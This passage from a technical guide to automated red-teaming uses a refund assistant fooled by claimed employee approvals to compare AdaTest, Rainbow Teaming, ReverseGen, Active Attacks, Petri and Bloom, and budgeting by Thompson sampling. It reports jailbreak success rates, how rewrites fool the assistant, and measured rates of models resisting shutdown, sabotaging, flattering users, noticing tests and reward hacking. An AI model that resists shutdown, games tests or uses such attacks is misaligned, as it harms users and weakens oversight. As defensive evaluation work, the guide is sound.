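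ADASYN labels each new point as rare without checking, whereas a tester has to run the target on each new point to see whether the target fails. The first formula can also direct many new tests at a false alarm, which gets a high difficulty because it usually has safe results all around it. Galli argues in *ADASYN* that moving a classifier's decision threshold gives the same result as adding the synthetic points. Testers can't use a threshold change instead, because they need the new cases themselves.

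### Why text needs a generator

Two customer messages cannot be averaged directly. A program can turn each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and average the two lists. But the average may not match any sentence, and turning it back into text requires another language model.

Similar texts can also get very different results. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, tested a commercial Microsoft classifier that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive, but "I really like this place" as neutral. Putting "not" before "approved" in a message to the refund assistant barely changes the text but makes it a different test.

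Older programs varied text by swapping synonyms, adding typing errors or filling in templates, and each of these techniques suits only a narrow kind of failure. A language model can follow an instruction such as "keep the claimed approval, change the amount and make the customer sound rushed". The new tests are usually fluent, but some may no longer test the same rule, so methods that use language models also need a way to discard those.

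### A person keeps the valid tests

Ribeiro and Lundberg's system, AdaTest, leaves the throwing out to a person. It used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, so its numbers are history, but later methods have kept much of its loop. A test in AdaTest is an input together with an expectation, for example that the classifier shouldn't label a neutral sentence about immigrants as negative. The failure score can be the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. One round goes like this:

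1. The program selects about seven accepted tests on one topic, favouring those with high failure scores but leaving room for variety and chance.
2. It puts them in a prompt, usually with the highest scores last, where they influence GPT-3's output most.
3. GPT-3 continues the list, typically 25 to 150 separate times.
4. The program runs the target on every proposal and sorts the results by failure score.
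5. A person reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics. These go into later prompts.

Showing GPT-3 several failures together is the closest method here to interpolating between neighbours. The search can move towards failures even when it starts from tests that pass. One participant in a study accepted a series of suggested complaints about food, and the classifier's confidence that the complaint was positive rose from 0 to 0.28, then 0.6, then 0.94.

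Step 5 is essential because sorting by failure score also brings faulty tests to the top. In one example, GPT-3 proposed a sentence in which the speaker is tired of being silenced, and the test required the classifier not to label it negative. The sentence is plainly negative, so a correct label counted as a failure.

Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with experience in machine learning to find failures in the Microsoft classifier and in GPT-2, an early language model, with eight minutes for each task. The participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, a tool based on templates. The researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting. Participants did worse with AdaTest in only one of the 80 combinations of person and task, and by a single test.

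In a second study, 24 participants with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that a Google classifier marked as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with an interface where they wrote every statement themselves. This comparison is weaker because everyone used the other interface first, for five minutes, and then AdaTest for ten, so some of the gain could come from practice.

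Old tests are also useful when the target changes. The researchers developed a small set of tests on Microsoft's classifier and then ran them on Google's, where most topics showed failures immediately. The immigration topic didn't, but one round of new suggestions found some. A repaired model also needs new tests. After the researchers trained a sentiment model on the failing sentences about immigration, it often labeled even very positive or negative sentences on the topic as neutral. Similarly, a shop that had trained its assistant to refuse quoted approvals would need tests in which the approval is real.

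### Using the target's answers

In AdaTest, GPT-3 receives earlier tests but not the target's reasoning about them. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) give the generator both. They first run the target on an ordinary benchmark and save its answers, its written reasoning and a score for each answer. A second language model, the profiler, receives groups of these results. It writes a guess about what causes the failures, such as "the target accepts a false claim if the question repeats it", and then new questions to test that guess.

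The program discards the questions that the target answers correctly, checks correctness with a judge, and uses embeddings to measure how varied the questions are. Another step groups the remaining questions into short descriptions of recurring weaknesses, which the researchers call tasks. Finally, they rank the tasks by novelty. A task ranks high if models' results on it don't follow their ranking on the original benchmark, which often means that strong models fail where weaker ones succeed.

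A question with a wrong answer key can also come out high in that ranking, because a strong model is marked down for the right answer while a weak model makes the mistake that matches the key. A person should therefore check the most novel tasks first.

Forecasts can be checked for consistency without an answer key. The target estimates the probability of $A$, of $B$ if $A$ happens, and of both, and the three numbers should satisfy $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$. If they don't, the estimates are inconsistent whatever happens later. GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.62 with DeepSeek-R1 as the profiler, but 0.33 with the weaker Llama 3.1 70B. A tester who uses a weak model to generate tests may therefore find few failures in a target that has many.

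Brown and colleagues also tested whether seeing the target's reasoning helps the profiler. They compared a profiler that saw reasoning and marks with one that saw only marks and one that saw randomly chosen questions. Seeing the reasoning led to harder questions about legal contracts, but it gave no consistent advantage on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions or on judging whether a remark is polite. It probably helps most when the failure occurs partway through a chain of steps. The refund assistant may fail this way, for instance if it looks up the order, reads a note, treats the note as an approval and pays.

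The method produced hundreds of tasks across six areas. Questions written against strong models usually worked on weaker ones too. The method's attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded for 16 of 50 harmful requests (32%), compared with 6 (12%) for PAIR, an older method that rewrites a prompt after each refusal. However, the generator started with examples of attacks that had already worked, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from adapting.

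### Keeping one best prompt per category

A search that always builds on its highest scores tends to keep producing the same kind of failure. *Quality-diversity search* is a family of methods that prevent this by collecting good solutions of many kinds. A simple member of the family is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. It divides all possible solutions into the cells of a grid and keeps only the best one found in each. If $d(x)$ is the cell that solution $x$ belongs to and $f(x)$ is now its score, the search looks for

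$$x_z^* = \arg\max_{x:\; d(x)=z} f(x) \quad \text{for every cell } z.$$

Rainbow Teaming applies this to prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud, by ten attack styles, such as role play. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The program picks a prompt at random from the archive. It also picks a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompt scores badly.
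2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once for the new cell's risk category and once for its style.
3. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
4. The target answers the new prompt.
5. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer stays.

ADASYN puts most of its new points around the hardest cases. Rainbow Teaming sends new prompts to cells where the search has had little success and borrows material from cells where it has had more. It chooses the cell in advance, so no classifier has to sort the prompts afterwards and the language model can't neglect a whole category.

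After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the 100 archived prompts as successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% as successful against two other small models. The search had selected these 100 prompts over many others, so the percentages are an even worse estimate of how often the models fail in use than the discovered failure rate is. In a version that searched for prompts that elicit help with cyberattacks, an automatic judge counted every archived prompt as a success, but human experts counted 80% to 94%, depending on the target model.

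Borrowing prompts from other cells helps, since the full method had more success than a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. When the researchers used the system to find trivia questions that Llama 2 gets wrong, it filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% when questions were written from scratch.

The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 of the prompts they had found. On 300 held-out prompts from the same search, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new run of Rainbow Teaming against the retrained model still reached 39%. The training had helped, but a tester who reused only prompts from the earlier search would have thought the problem was almost gone.

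The tester has to choose the grid, which is easier in some settings than others. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used the same kind of archive to find mistakes by AI players in a football video game, where the grid divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. Text has no comparable grid, so someone has to write the lists of categories, and the search never targets a kind of failure that isn't on them.

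### Grouping prompts without a fixed grid

*Speciation* replaces the lists with groups that form during the search. Shelar (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, added it to a program that searches for prompts that draw toxic responses. The program measures the distance between two prompts as

$$d = 0.7\,d_{\text{prompt}} + 0.3\,d_{\text{response}},$$

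where $d_{\text{prompt}}$ compares the embeddings of the prompts, and $d_{\text{response}}$ compares eight scores that Google's Perspective API gives the target's responses, including the one for toxicity. Each group, or *species*, has a leader, which is its highest-scoring prompt. A new prompt joins the group with the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25, and otherwise goes into a reserve from which new groups can form. A group keeps at most 25 prompts. If it supplies parents for seven generations without improving, the program stops using it.

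In five runs, the highest toxicity score was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without them. Each number is the maximum over all the runs, so one lucky run could account for the gap. Shelar and Desell (2026) repeated the comparison in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, with seven runs of about 1,000 tests each, and added RainbowPlus, a newer system with a fixed grid. This time the median peak was lowest with species and highest with RainbowPlus, though the differences were small enough to be chance. RainbowPlus also found toxic responses sooner, and its 50 best prompts varied more in meaning, while the species version produced more tight clusters of similar prompts. RainbowPlus makes bigger changes at each step, so the species version might catch up in a longer run, but nobody has shown this.

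Speciation also requires a way to decide whether two prompts are alike. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, compared two measures on 3,139 old prompts. One compares embeddings, and the other uses a model to predict whether each prompt implies the other. They combined each measure with two ways of forming groups, by distance from a leader or by chains of similar prompts. A chain can group A with C because both resemble B, even if A and C have little in common. With implication and chains, 96% of the grouped prompts landed in a single group. About 81% were off the topic of their group, compared with 1.7% for embeddings and chains.

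The researchers ran each of the four combinations ten times, with 2,000 tests per run. With chains, the 50 best prompts had a median score of 0.80 under either measure. The medians were 0.69 and 0.63 with leaders, and 0.60 with no species. But the runs varied so much that chains may have no real advantage over leaders. In every version, the best prompts became more alike as the search went on. The number of species is a poor measure of how many kinds of failure a search has found. The version with implication and chains typically ended with only two species and still tied for the highest score, while versions with dozens of species didn't consistently keep their best prompts more varied.

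All this work used one small open model as both generator and target, and the scoring was automatic. For a rule as narrow as the refund rule, a short list of categories plus a reserve for everything else is probably better. Speciation makes more sense when the tester can't say in advance what the categories should be.

### Two rounds on the refund assistant

The shop starts with four messages. It runs each one five times, because the assistant's behaviour varies, and records the highest grade (as before, 0.5 is a half-filled refund form and 1 is money sent). A complaint about a late parcel and a threat of a bad review both get 0. The other two messages get 0.5. In one, seed P, the customer writes that an employee approved the refund by phone. In the other, seed Q, the customer wants refunds on two orders, only one of which has an approval on record.

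P and Q have the same grade, so each gets three new tests.

| Round 1 test | Grade |
|---|---|
| P, in politer words | 0.5 |
| P, with the employee's name and the date of the call | 1 |
| P, with an order number that doesn't exist | 0 |
| Q, with the two orders in reverse | 0.5 |
| Q, describing the two orders as one purchase | 1 |
| Q, with an approval on record for both orders | 1 |

The last test isn't a failure, because both refunds were authorized. The simple grade depends only on whether money went out, so the shop's log program must check for approvals before this message is used as a seed. The assistant can't fail the test with the nonexistent order, because it has no order to refund. The second round builds on the two real failures that remain, the named employee and the single purchase.

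| Round 2 test | Grade |
|---|---|
| Named employee, reworded | 1 |
| Named employee, different amount | 1 |
| Named employee, with spelling mistakes | 1 |
| Named employee, without the date | 1 |
| Date of the call, without the name | 0.5 |
| Single purchase, with three orders | 1 |
| Named employee and single purchase together | 1 |
| Named employee, plus a page of imitation order-system text | 1 |

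Seven of the eight tests fail, up from two real failures out of six in the first round. But the second round found no new weakness, because each of the seven failures contains something that had already caused a failure on its own. The most informative result is the 0.5, which suggests that the assistant responds to the name and not the date, though the shop should run that message more than five times before relying on this finding.

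With a grid, the shop could have used some of these tests to try new combinations. If the rows list what the customer claims and the columns list what the customer wants, the cell that pairs a claim about a named employee with a request for a gift card is still empty. A test there could expose a weakness the shop hasn't seen, provided that its log program also checks for gift cards.

### Duplicates, invalid tests and unlikely messages

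Counting paraphrases as new failures makes a search look more successful than it is. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the step that discards rewrites too close to their parent prompt, the archive's success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the average overlap between its prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A tester who looked only at the success rate would pick the worse archive. Even with the step switched on, the program compares a new prompt only with its parent, so two prompts with different parents can still be nearly identical.

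It helps to record which seed each test descends from. In the version with implication and chains, Shelar and Desell found 70 ungrouped prompts that scored above 0.9. These came from only seven seed topics, and 34 came from a single seed about attacking databases. If the shop's count of failures keeps rising but the number of seeds behind them doesn't, the search is probably rewording what it has already found. To decide whether two failures are the same, the shop can remove one detail at a time, as in the second round, or check whether one repair stops both.

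*Invalid tests* are harder to notice because a test with a wrong expectation often gets a top score. The shop can have someone read a few of the highest-scoring tests each round and write down what the assistant should have done, without seeing the scorer's explanation. If the share of tests they reject rises from one round to the next, the generator is learning from faulty examples. Tests that can't fail show up as a group of messages that keep scoring 0 however the generator changes them. A program can catch many of these before they run, for example by checking that the order exists and has no approval.

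*Drift towards messages that no user would send* happens when each rewrite is only slightly odder than the last. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that in the first version of Rainbow Teaming, the rewritten prompts became so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier that scored them. A person reading one message at a time may not notice the drift, especially if the supposed sender is unlike the reader. In AdaTest's second study, participants had to stick to statements that somebody on the relevant political side would be happy to post. Other people confirmed that the statements met this requirement about twice as often when participants wrote for their own side as when they wrote for the other.

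The shop's support staff are therefore better judges than its engineers. Every few rounds, they could try to pick out the generated messages from a set that also contains real ones. If they can do it easily, the generator should be seeded with real messages again. The odd messages that caused wrongful refunds, like the one with the page of fake order-system text, belong on a separate list, because ordinary customers won't write them but somebody trying to cheat the shop might.

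## Training or instructing a model to search for failures

AdaTest and Rainbow Teaming put some of the inputs that made the target fail into the next prompt, but their language models stay the same throughout a run and get no better at finding failures. A tester can instead train the generator on the results, so that it becomes more likely to write inputs that make the target fail. A cheaper option is to give a strong general-purpose model written instructions and let it hold whole conversations with the target.

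*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) started the work on trained generators. One language model writes prompts, the target answers them, and a classifier flags the harmful answers. In the simplest version, the first model writes a very large number of prompts and the tester keeps those that led to flagged answers. In other versions, the first model also learns, either by imitating those prompts or through reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as the reward.

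### When training is worth its cost

Training a generator takes a lot of tests. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues trained a generator on 36,220 instructions and got the best results on familiar goals after three passes, which means running and scoring at least 108,660 attacks. The shop could expect a wrongful refund after about 15,000 random messages, so training a generator to test one rule on one assistant would take far more tests than random testing.

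Training a generator is easier to justify if the tester will reuse it, for instance on every new version of the assistant, or if the target is cheap to run. It can also be worthwhile when prompting rarely works. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, gave a small model, Llama-2-7b, a few harmful requests and asked for more. Only 0.47% of its prompts worked on the chat model Vicuna-7b, compared with 87.77% after they trained Llama. But it is worth trying a better prompt first. With detailed instructions, Padmakumar and colleagues' model succeeded 34% of the time before training.

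### What each part of the reward does

Let $q_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the generator writes message $x$, and $q_0(x)$ the same probability before training. Let $\hat r(x)$ be the average score of the target's responses to $x$, which for a pass-or-fail scorer is the chance of a flagged failure. Training looks for the generator that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\big[\hat r(x)+\gamma\,n(x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\theta\,\|\,q_0).$$

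The term $n(x)$ is a bonus for messages that differ from earlier ones. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\,(q_\theta(x)/q_0(x))$, which grows as the generator's messages become less like those it wrote before training. The coefficients $\gamma$ and $\beta$ weight these two terms.

Without the bonus, the best possible generator has a simple form, which Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) give in *Active Attacks*:

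$$q^*(x)\;\propto\;q_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the shop's untrained generator writes each kind of message as often as customers do, and the assistant has only its two earlier weaknesses: quoted approvals (one message in a thousand, failing 20% of the time) and the garbled block (one in a million, failing 90%). The formula then gives these shares:

| $\beta$ | Ordinary messages | Quoted approvals | Garbled block |
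|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 0.07 | 71% | 1.2% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 98% |

With a strong penalty, the generator keeps writing ordinary messages that don't fail. With a weak one, it writes almost nothing but the garbled block. No value of $\beta$ raises the share of quoted approvals above about 1.3%, although they cause nearly all the wrongful refunds. (A real run may never reach this optimum, and could just as well get stuck on the first weakness it finds.)

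The bonus is meant to fix this. Once the generator has written many garbled blocks, another one earns less, so a quoted approval earns relatively more. But a program has to measure how different two messages are, usually by comparing their embeddings. Yun and colleagues found that generators trained for variety scored well on this measure while staying within a few categories of harm. One generator kept rewording requests for somebody's home address. So they also measured how often two prompts fell into different categories.

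Padmakumar and colleagues tried a diversity reward too. It sometimes made the attacks more varied and more successful on new goals, but it made training unstable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor generators.

### Learning from pairs of inputs

Li and colleagues avoid a graded reward altogether. Their method, ReverseGen, needs only to know whether each input caused a failure. It first trains the generator, which they call the proposer, to write more inputs like a small starting set. Then it repeats these steps:

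1. The proposer writes new inputs, and programs remove near-duplicates and invalid ones.
2. The target answers each input, and a scorer marks the answer as a failure or not.
3. The method pairs inputs that caused a failure, $x^+$, with inputs that didn't, $x^-$.
4. Training makes the proposer more likely to write $x^+$ and less likely to write $x^-$.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimization, a common way of training chat models on pairs of better and worse answers. Leaving out the examples in the proposer's prompt, it minimizes

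$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(x^+)}{q_0(x^+)}-\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(x^-)}{q_0(x^-)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the shop, $x^+$ could be the message that names an employee and $x^-$ the threat of a bad review. The fractions limit how far the proposer moves in one iteration. But $q_0$ here is the proposer from the previous iteration, so over several iterations it can still end up a long way from where it began.

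Against Vicuna-7b, the success rate of the Llama-2-7b proposer's prompts was 5% after the first training step, then 23%, 77% and 88% over three iterations. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, which was much harder to break, the same proposer's success rate rose from 0.47% to 8.47%, and a smaller proposer reached 10.44%. One likely reason for the slow start is that at 0.47%, a thousand prompts produce only about five failures to learn from.

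The paper claims over 18 times as many failures on Llama-2-7b-chat as "previous methods". That ratio matches a comparison with the proposer itself before it had learned from any failures. Curiosity, an earlier reinforcement-learning method with a novelty bonus, had a failure rate of 4.23% with the same starting model, so the gain over the best rival was about twofold. The later prompts may also have been partly repeats, since the proposer's score for novelty relative to prompts seen in training fell from 35 to 2.

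The researchers then trained Vicuna-7b to answer the discovered prompts safely. The average rate of harmful answers across three test sets fell from 10.9% to 0.7%. Training on prompts from a proposer that had never learned from failures lowered the rate to 2.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on adapting the proposer.

### Retraining the target between rounds

Another way to stop a search from returning to the same weakness is to repair the weakness. In Active Attacks, the generator trains as usual, and the program saves every prompt that scores above a threshold. At regular intervals, the program trains the target to refuse the saved prompts, so those prompts no longer earn a reward. It also resets the generator to its untrained state, because a generator that has specialized in one kind of attack tends to keep writing it. Yun and colleagues use five rounds by default and saw little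 further gain in variety after that.

Active Attacks adds this to a generator trained as a GFlowNet, a method that aims to write prompts in proportion to their reward rather than only the highest-scoring ones. To compare it with the same method against a fixed target, the researchers trained one copy of the target on each method's prompts and attacked it with the other's. The copy trained on the ordinary method's prompts failed on 31.28% of the Active Attacks prompts, while the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts failed on 0.07% of the ordinary ones. The paper reports this as a relative gain of more than 400 times, but that figure comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The 31.28% failure rate is more useful because it shows that the ordinary search had missed many failures.

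Four small target models withstood 99.71% of attacks from all the methods compared after training on Active Attacks prompts, and 91.00% after training on prompts from the ordinary search. The extra training added only 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours. The prompts also helped protect models the search had never attacked. Llama-3.3-70B withstood 99.28% of attacks after training on them, compared with 70.51% after training on the ordinary ones.

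Some of those "attacks" may not have exposed failures, though. One of the paper's examples is a question about whether it's wrong to dislike someone of another race, which many people might ask for good reasons. A target that learns to refuse such questions gets a better safety score from the classifier but becomes less useful. The researchers tested the retrained model on six general benchmarks and found no loss in performance, but those benchmarks don't measure needless refusals.

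The main drawback is that from the second round on, the search tests a retrained model instead of the one customers use. Suppose the shop retrains its assistant to refuse refunds when a customer names an employee, and the next round finds a new failure. The retraining may have caused it, which the shop can check by sending the same message to the original assistant. Retraining may also repair a related weakness before the search has found it. This is harder to detect, because the search will then miss a weakness that customers can still trigger in the original assistant. The problem matters less for Yun and colleagues, who want prompts to train on rather than a description of the original model. The method also needs access to the target's weights, which a shop that rents its model from another company may not have.

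### Rewards from a judge

These methods all need a scorer during training, and they used existing safety classifiers to score harmful text. Few classifiers exist for newer risks, such as an assistant leaking data through a web link. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA replaced the classifier with a language-model judge. From a description of each goal about a sentence long, a large model writes specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a rubric for recognizing success. The generator, Qwen3-8B, turns the examples and disguises into attacks. It receives a reward of 1 if the judge finds that the attack worked, 0 if it didn't and −0.2 if the output is malformed.

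On the goals used in training, the trained generator succeeded 85% of the time and the untrained one 33.89%. On goals it had never seen, the figures were 29.35% and 20.87%. (A second version, trained against Qwen3-8B as the target, reached 37.8%, but a tester who picked it for that score would be choosing on the test itself.)

The smaller gain, on the unseen goals, is better evidence because it was measured with detectors that had played no part in this training. They came from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner. The 85% comes from a judge using the same kind of rubric that supplied the reward, so it may include attacks that merely suit the rubric. The goals and the scorer changed together, so there is no way to tell how much of the drop from 85% comes from each, and no person checked the results. On some unseen goals every generator scored zero, because the large model had changed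 the goal so much that the detector no longer tested for it.

The team had earlier trained a generator directly against a single garak detector, and the generator more often learned to trigger the detector without a real success. They saw little of this problem when they used many goals and rubrics. The first version of Rainbow Teaming had the same problem with its classifier.

### An auditor that holds conversations

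Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that needs no training. The tester writes an instruction in ordinary language, such as "play a customer who says an employee approved the refund, and see whether the assistant pays". A strong language model, called the auditor, plans the scenario, invents the customer and the assistant's tools, and holds the conversation. When the assistant calls a tool, the auditor writes the result. At the end, a judge scores the transcript. (Petri calls the instruction a seed, but it describes a scenario and isn't a finished test input.)

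Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes rollback, a tool that lets the auditor return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else if the assistant refuses. The auditor keeps a record of the abandoned attempt, which the assistant can no longer see. For example, if a bare claim of approval fails, the auditor can go back and add the employee's name. If the fifth attempt works, the tester should record all five, because recording only the successful one would make the assistant look easier to fool than it is.

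Early versions of the auditor gave up after one refusal or pushed until the target complied. Some asked leading questions. For example, in tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities should know, so the test measured whether the model followed hints. Anthropic improved the instructions but says the balance is still imperfect. It also found that models were not especially good at inventing strategies from scratch, so specific instructions worked better.

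For Petri's first release, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target. Anthropic advises readers to compare scores between models rather than rely on absolute values, because many of the instructions weren't designed to produce the behaviour being scored. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, whose *Inspect Petri* now lists over 170 built-in instructions.

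Invented tool results are a weakness when testing the refund rule, because the auditor might write an approval into the order record by mistake, and then a refund would be correct. The shop would do better to connect the auditor to its copy of the real system and use the log program to check whether a refund broke the rule.

### Bloom and the elicitation rate

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool for measuring one behaviour across many scenarios. The tester supplies a description and, if they like, a few example transcripts. Bloom then works in four stages:

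1. *Understanding*: a model writes out what the behaviour is and how it might appear.
2. *Ideation*: a model invents scenarios meant to bring it out, each with a situation, a user and a set of tools.
3. *Rollout*: a model plays each scenario with the target, writing the user's messages and the tool results.
4. *Judgment*: a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and another model summarizes the whole set.

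The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of runs that score at least 7. With $n$ runs and scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$,

$$E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge 7].$$

This is a kind of discovered failure rate, because Bloom writes the scenarios to provoke the behaviour.

To validate the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand. The rank correlation with their scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.47 for GPT-5. GPT-5's figure may be lower partly because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions while looking at the mistakes of Claude models. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, so a tester with a new behaviour still has to label some. A rank correlation also shows only that the judge puts transcripts in roughly the right order, while the elicitation rate depends on whether it puts them on the correct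 side of the cut-off at 7. Agreement was best at the top and bottom of the scale.

A second check compared models secretly instructed to behave oddly with the same models without the instructions. It covered ten behaviors, such as flattering the user. Bloom's rates separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

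The team ran Bloom on 16 models, with three sets of 100 runs for each of four behaviours and Claude Opus 4.1 in every role except the target's. These rates come from Anthropic's published chart:

| Model | Feeding a user's delusions | Sabotage when told to | Resisting shutdown | Favouring itself as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 43% |
| Most GPT models | 9–52% | 12–49% | 15–67% | 53–61% |

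Claude models had the lowest rates overall and DeepSeek V3 some of the highest, at 70% to 91% on most behaviours. An Anthropic model ran the tests and scored the results, which raises concern about bias towards Claude models, but it did not give them low rates on everything. Opus 4.1 had a rate of 85% on resisting shutdown. The newest Claude models were also among the few whose outputs repeatedly included remarks about being tested, so part of their advantage may not carry over to real use.

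The choice of model in the other roles also matters. For one of the odd behaviours, growing steadily more cheerful during a conversation, the average scores of the instructed and ordinary models differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 when other models did.

### Which parts adapt

Petri and Bloom both produce a great variety of tests, and it is easy to mistake this for adaptation.

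| Method | What a failure changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| ReverseGen | The generator, after each iteration | The target, until the search is over |
| Active Attacks | The generator, and later the target | The scorer |
| NVIDIA's general model | The generator, during training only | Everything, once the model attacks new goals |
| Petri | What the auditor tries next in the same conversation | All other conversations |
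| Bloom | At most the next message in the same conversation | The list of scenarios |

Petri gives each instruction to a separate auditor, without the other auditors' findings. Bloom finishes its scenarios before the target answers any of them, so it doesn't write new ones around a weakness that one exposes. With both tools, the next run can build on earlier failures only after a person reads the transcripts and either revises the instructions or adds the failures as examples. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri first to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to measure it. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* makes this easier by putting the two in one framework.

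### What the auditor has read

One way to make an auditor adaptive is to show it the target's earlier failures. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using Petri to audit coding agents, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. Some auditors received nothing extra. Some received an open-source codebase as inspiration, which earlier work had found to make audits more realistic. Others could browse the target's transcripts from a related benchmark, sorted by whether the behaviour being audited had appeared. The researchers ran 20 audits for each combination, and three judges scored every transcript from 1 to 10.

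They looked at three behaviours. For sycophancy and for following harmful instructions, neither transcripts nor the codebase had a consistent effect. The analysis of harmful instructions leaves out GPT-5.6's audits because the model refused so much of the task. For reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task, the effects were large and opposite. Transcripts multiplied the odds of a higher score by 24.7 (95% interval 12.4 to 49.2), while the codebase multiplied them by 0.28 (0.15 to 0.52). If half of the audits would otherwise score above a given level, about 96% would do so with transcripts and 22% with the codebase.

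When Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself, the average score was 4.8 with no extra material, 9.1 with transcripts and 1.3 with the codebase. Scores rose with transcripts for all four pairs of auditor and target. With the codebase, they fell clearly only for the two pairs with Grok as auditor, but the other two pairs' scores could not have fallen much because they were already near the bottom of the scale.

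The auditors with transcripts had also received the benchmark's abstract, a short summary of what it tests and how. When Slater and colleagues reran the audits with only the abstract, most of the increase remained, so the auditors seem to have benefited mainly from a good description of the trick rather than from past failures. In a differently worded version of the reward-hacking test, transcripts made no difference to the same judges' scores, while a library of codebases lowered the scores in three of the four pairs.

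The researchers don't know why codebases lower the scores. The auditor may become less inventive when it works within somebody else's code, which would make the audit worse at finding failures. Or the target may take fewer shortcuts when the task looks real, in which case the lower score is closer to what users would see.

Changing the auditor also changed the scores. With no extra material, Grok 4.5 averaged 1.7 for reward hacking when GPT-5.6 was the auditor and 4.8 when Grok was. A shop that switched auditors between two versions of its assistant could easily mistake such a difference for a change in the assistant. To find out whether its auditor learns from past transcripts, the shop should also run a second auditor that gets only a sentence about the weakness, such as "the assistant tends to believe customers who name an employee", and compare the results.

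## Dividing the test budget and deciding when to stop

Once a run has found one weakness, each remaining test can go to that weakness or to something the run has hardly tried. Suppose the shop can run 1,000 tests and has just learned that the assistant refunds customers who name an employee. More tests of that kind would produce more failures and show which details matter. But the fiftieth failure with a named employee adds very little, and those tests could have found a problem with gift cards instead. If the shop spread its tests evenly, most of them would go to messages the assistant handles well.

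Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Most adaptive testing systems use one of its standard solutions.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for the failure rate of each category of test. Before each test, the program draws one random failure rate from every distribution and tests the category with the highest draw. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) starts every category with a uniform distribution, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $f$ failures in $n$ tests, the distribution becomes

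$$\text{Beta}(f+1,\; n-f+1), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{f+1}{n+2}.$$

Suppose the shop has tested three categories so far:

| Category | Failures | Tests | Distribution | Mean | Chance of getting the next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named employee | 3 | 10 | Beta(4, 8) | 0.33 | 65.1% |
| Threat of a bad review | 0 | 10 | Beta(1, 11) | 0.08 | 2.5% |
| Gift card | 0 | 2 | Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 | 32.4% |

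A program that always picked the highest mean would test the named employee again. Thompson sampling picks the gift card almost a third of the time, because two passes are weak evidence. Even if the assistant failed half of all gift card tests, it would pass two in a row a quarter of the time. Ten passes are stronger evidence, so the review threat gets few further tests. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives a similar example in which the program picks an uncertain option about 18% of the time and almost never picks one that is clearly worse.

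The method values every failure equally, as a gambler values payouts from a slot machine, but repeated failures are worth less to a tester. Testers can correct for this by letting $f$ count only failures that differ from earlier ones, so that a category gets fewer tests once it yields only paraphrases of known failures. They also have to keep false alarms out of $f$.

### A minimum for every category

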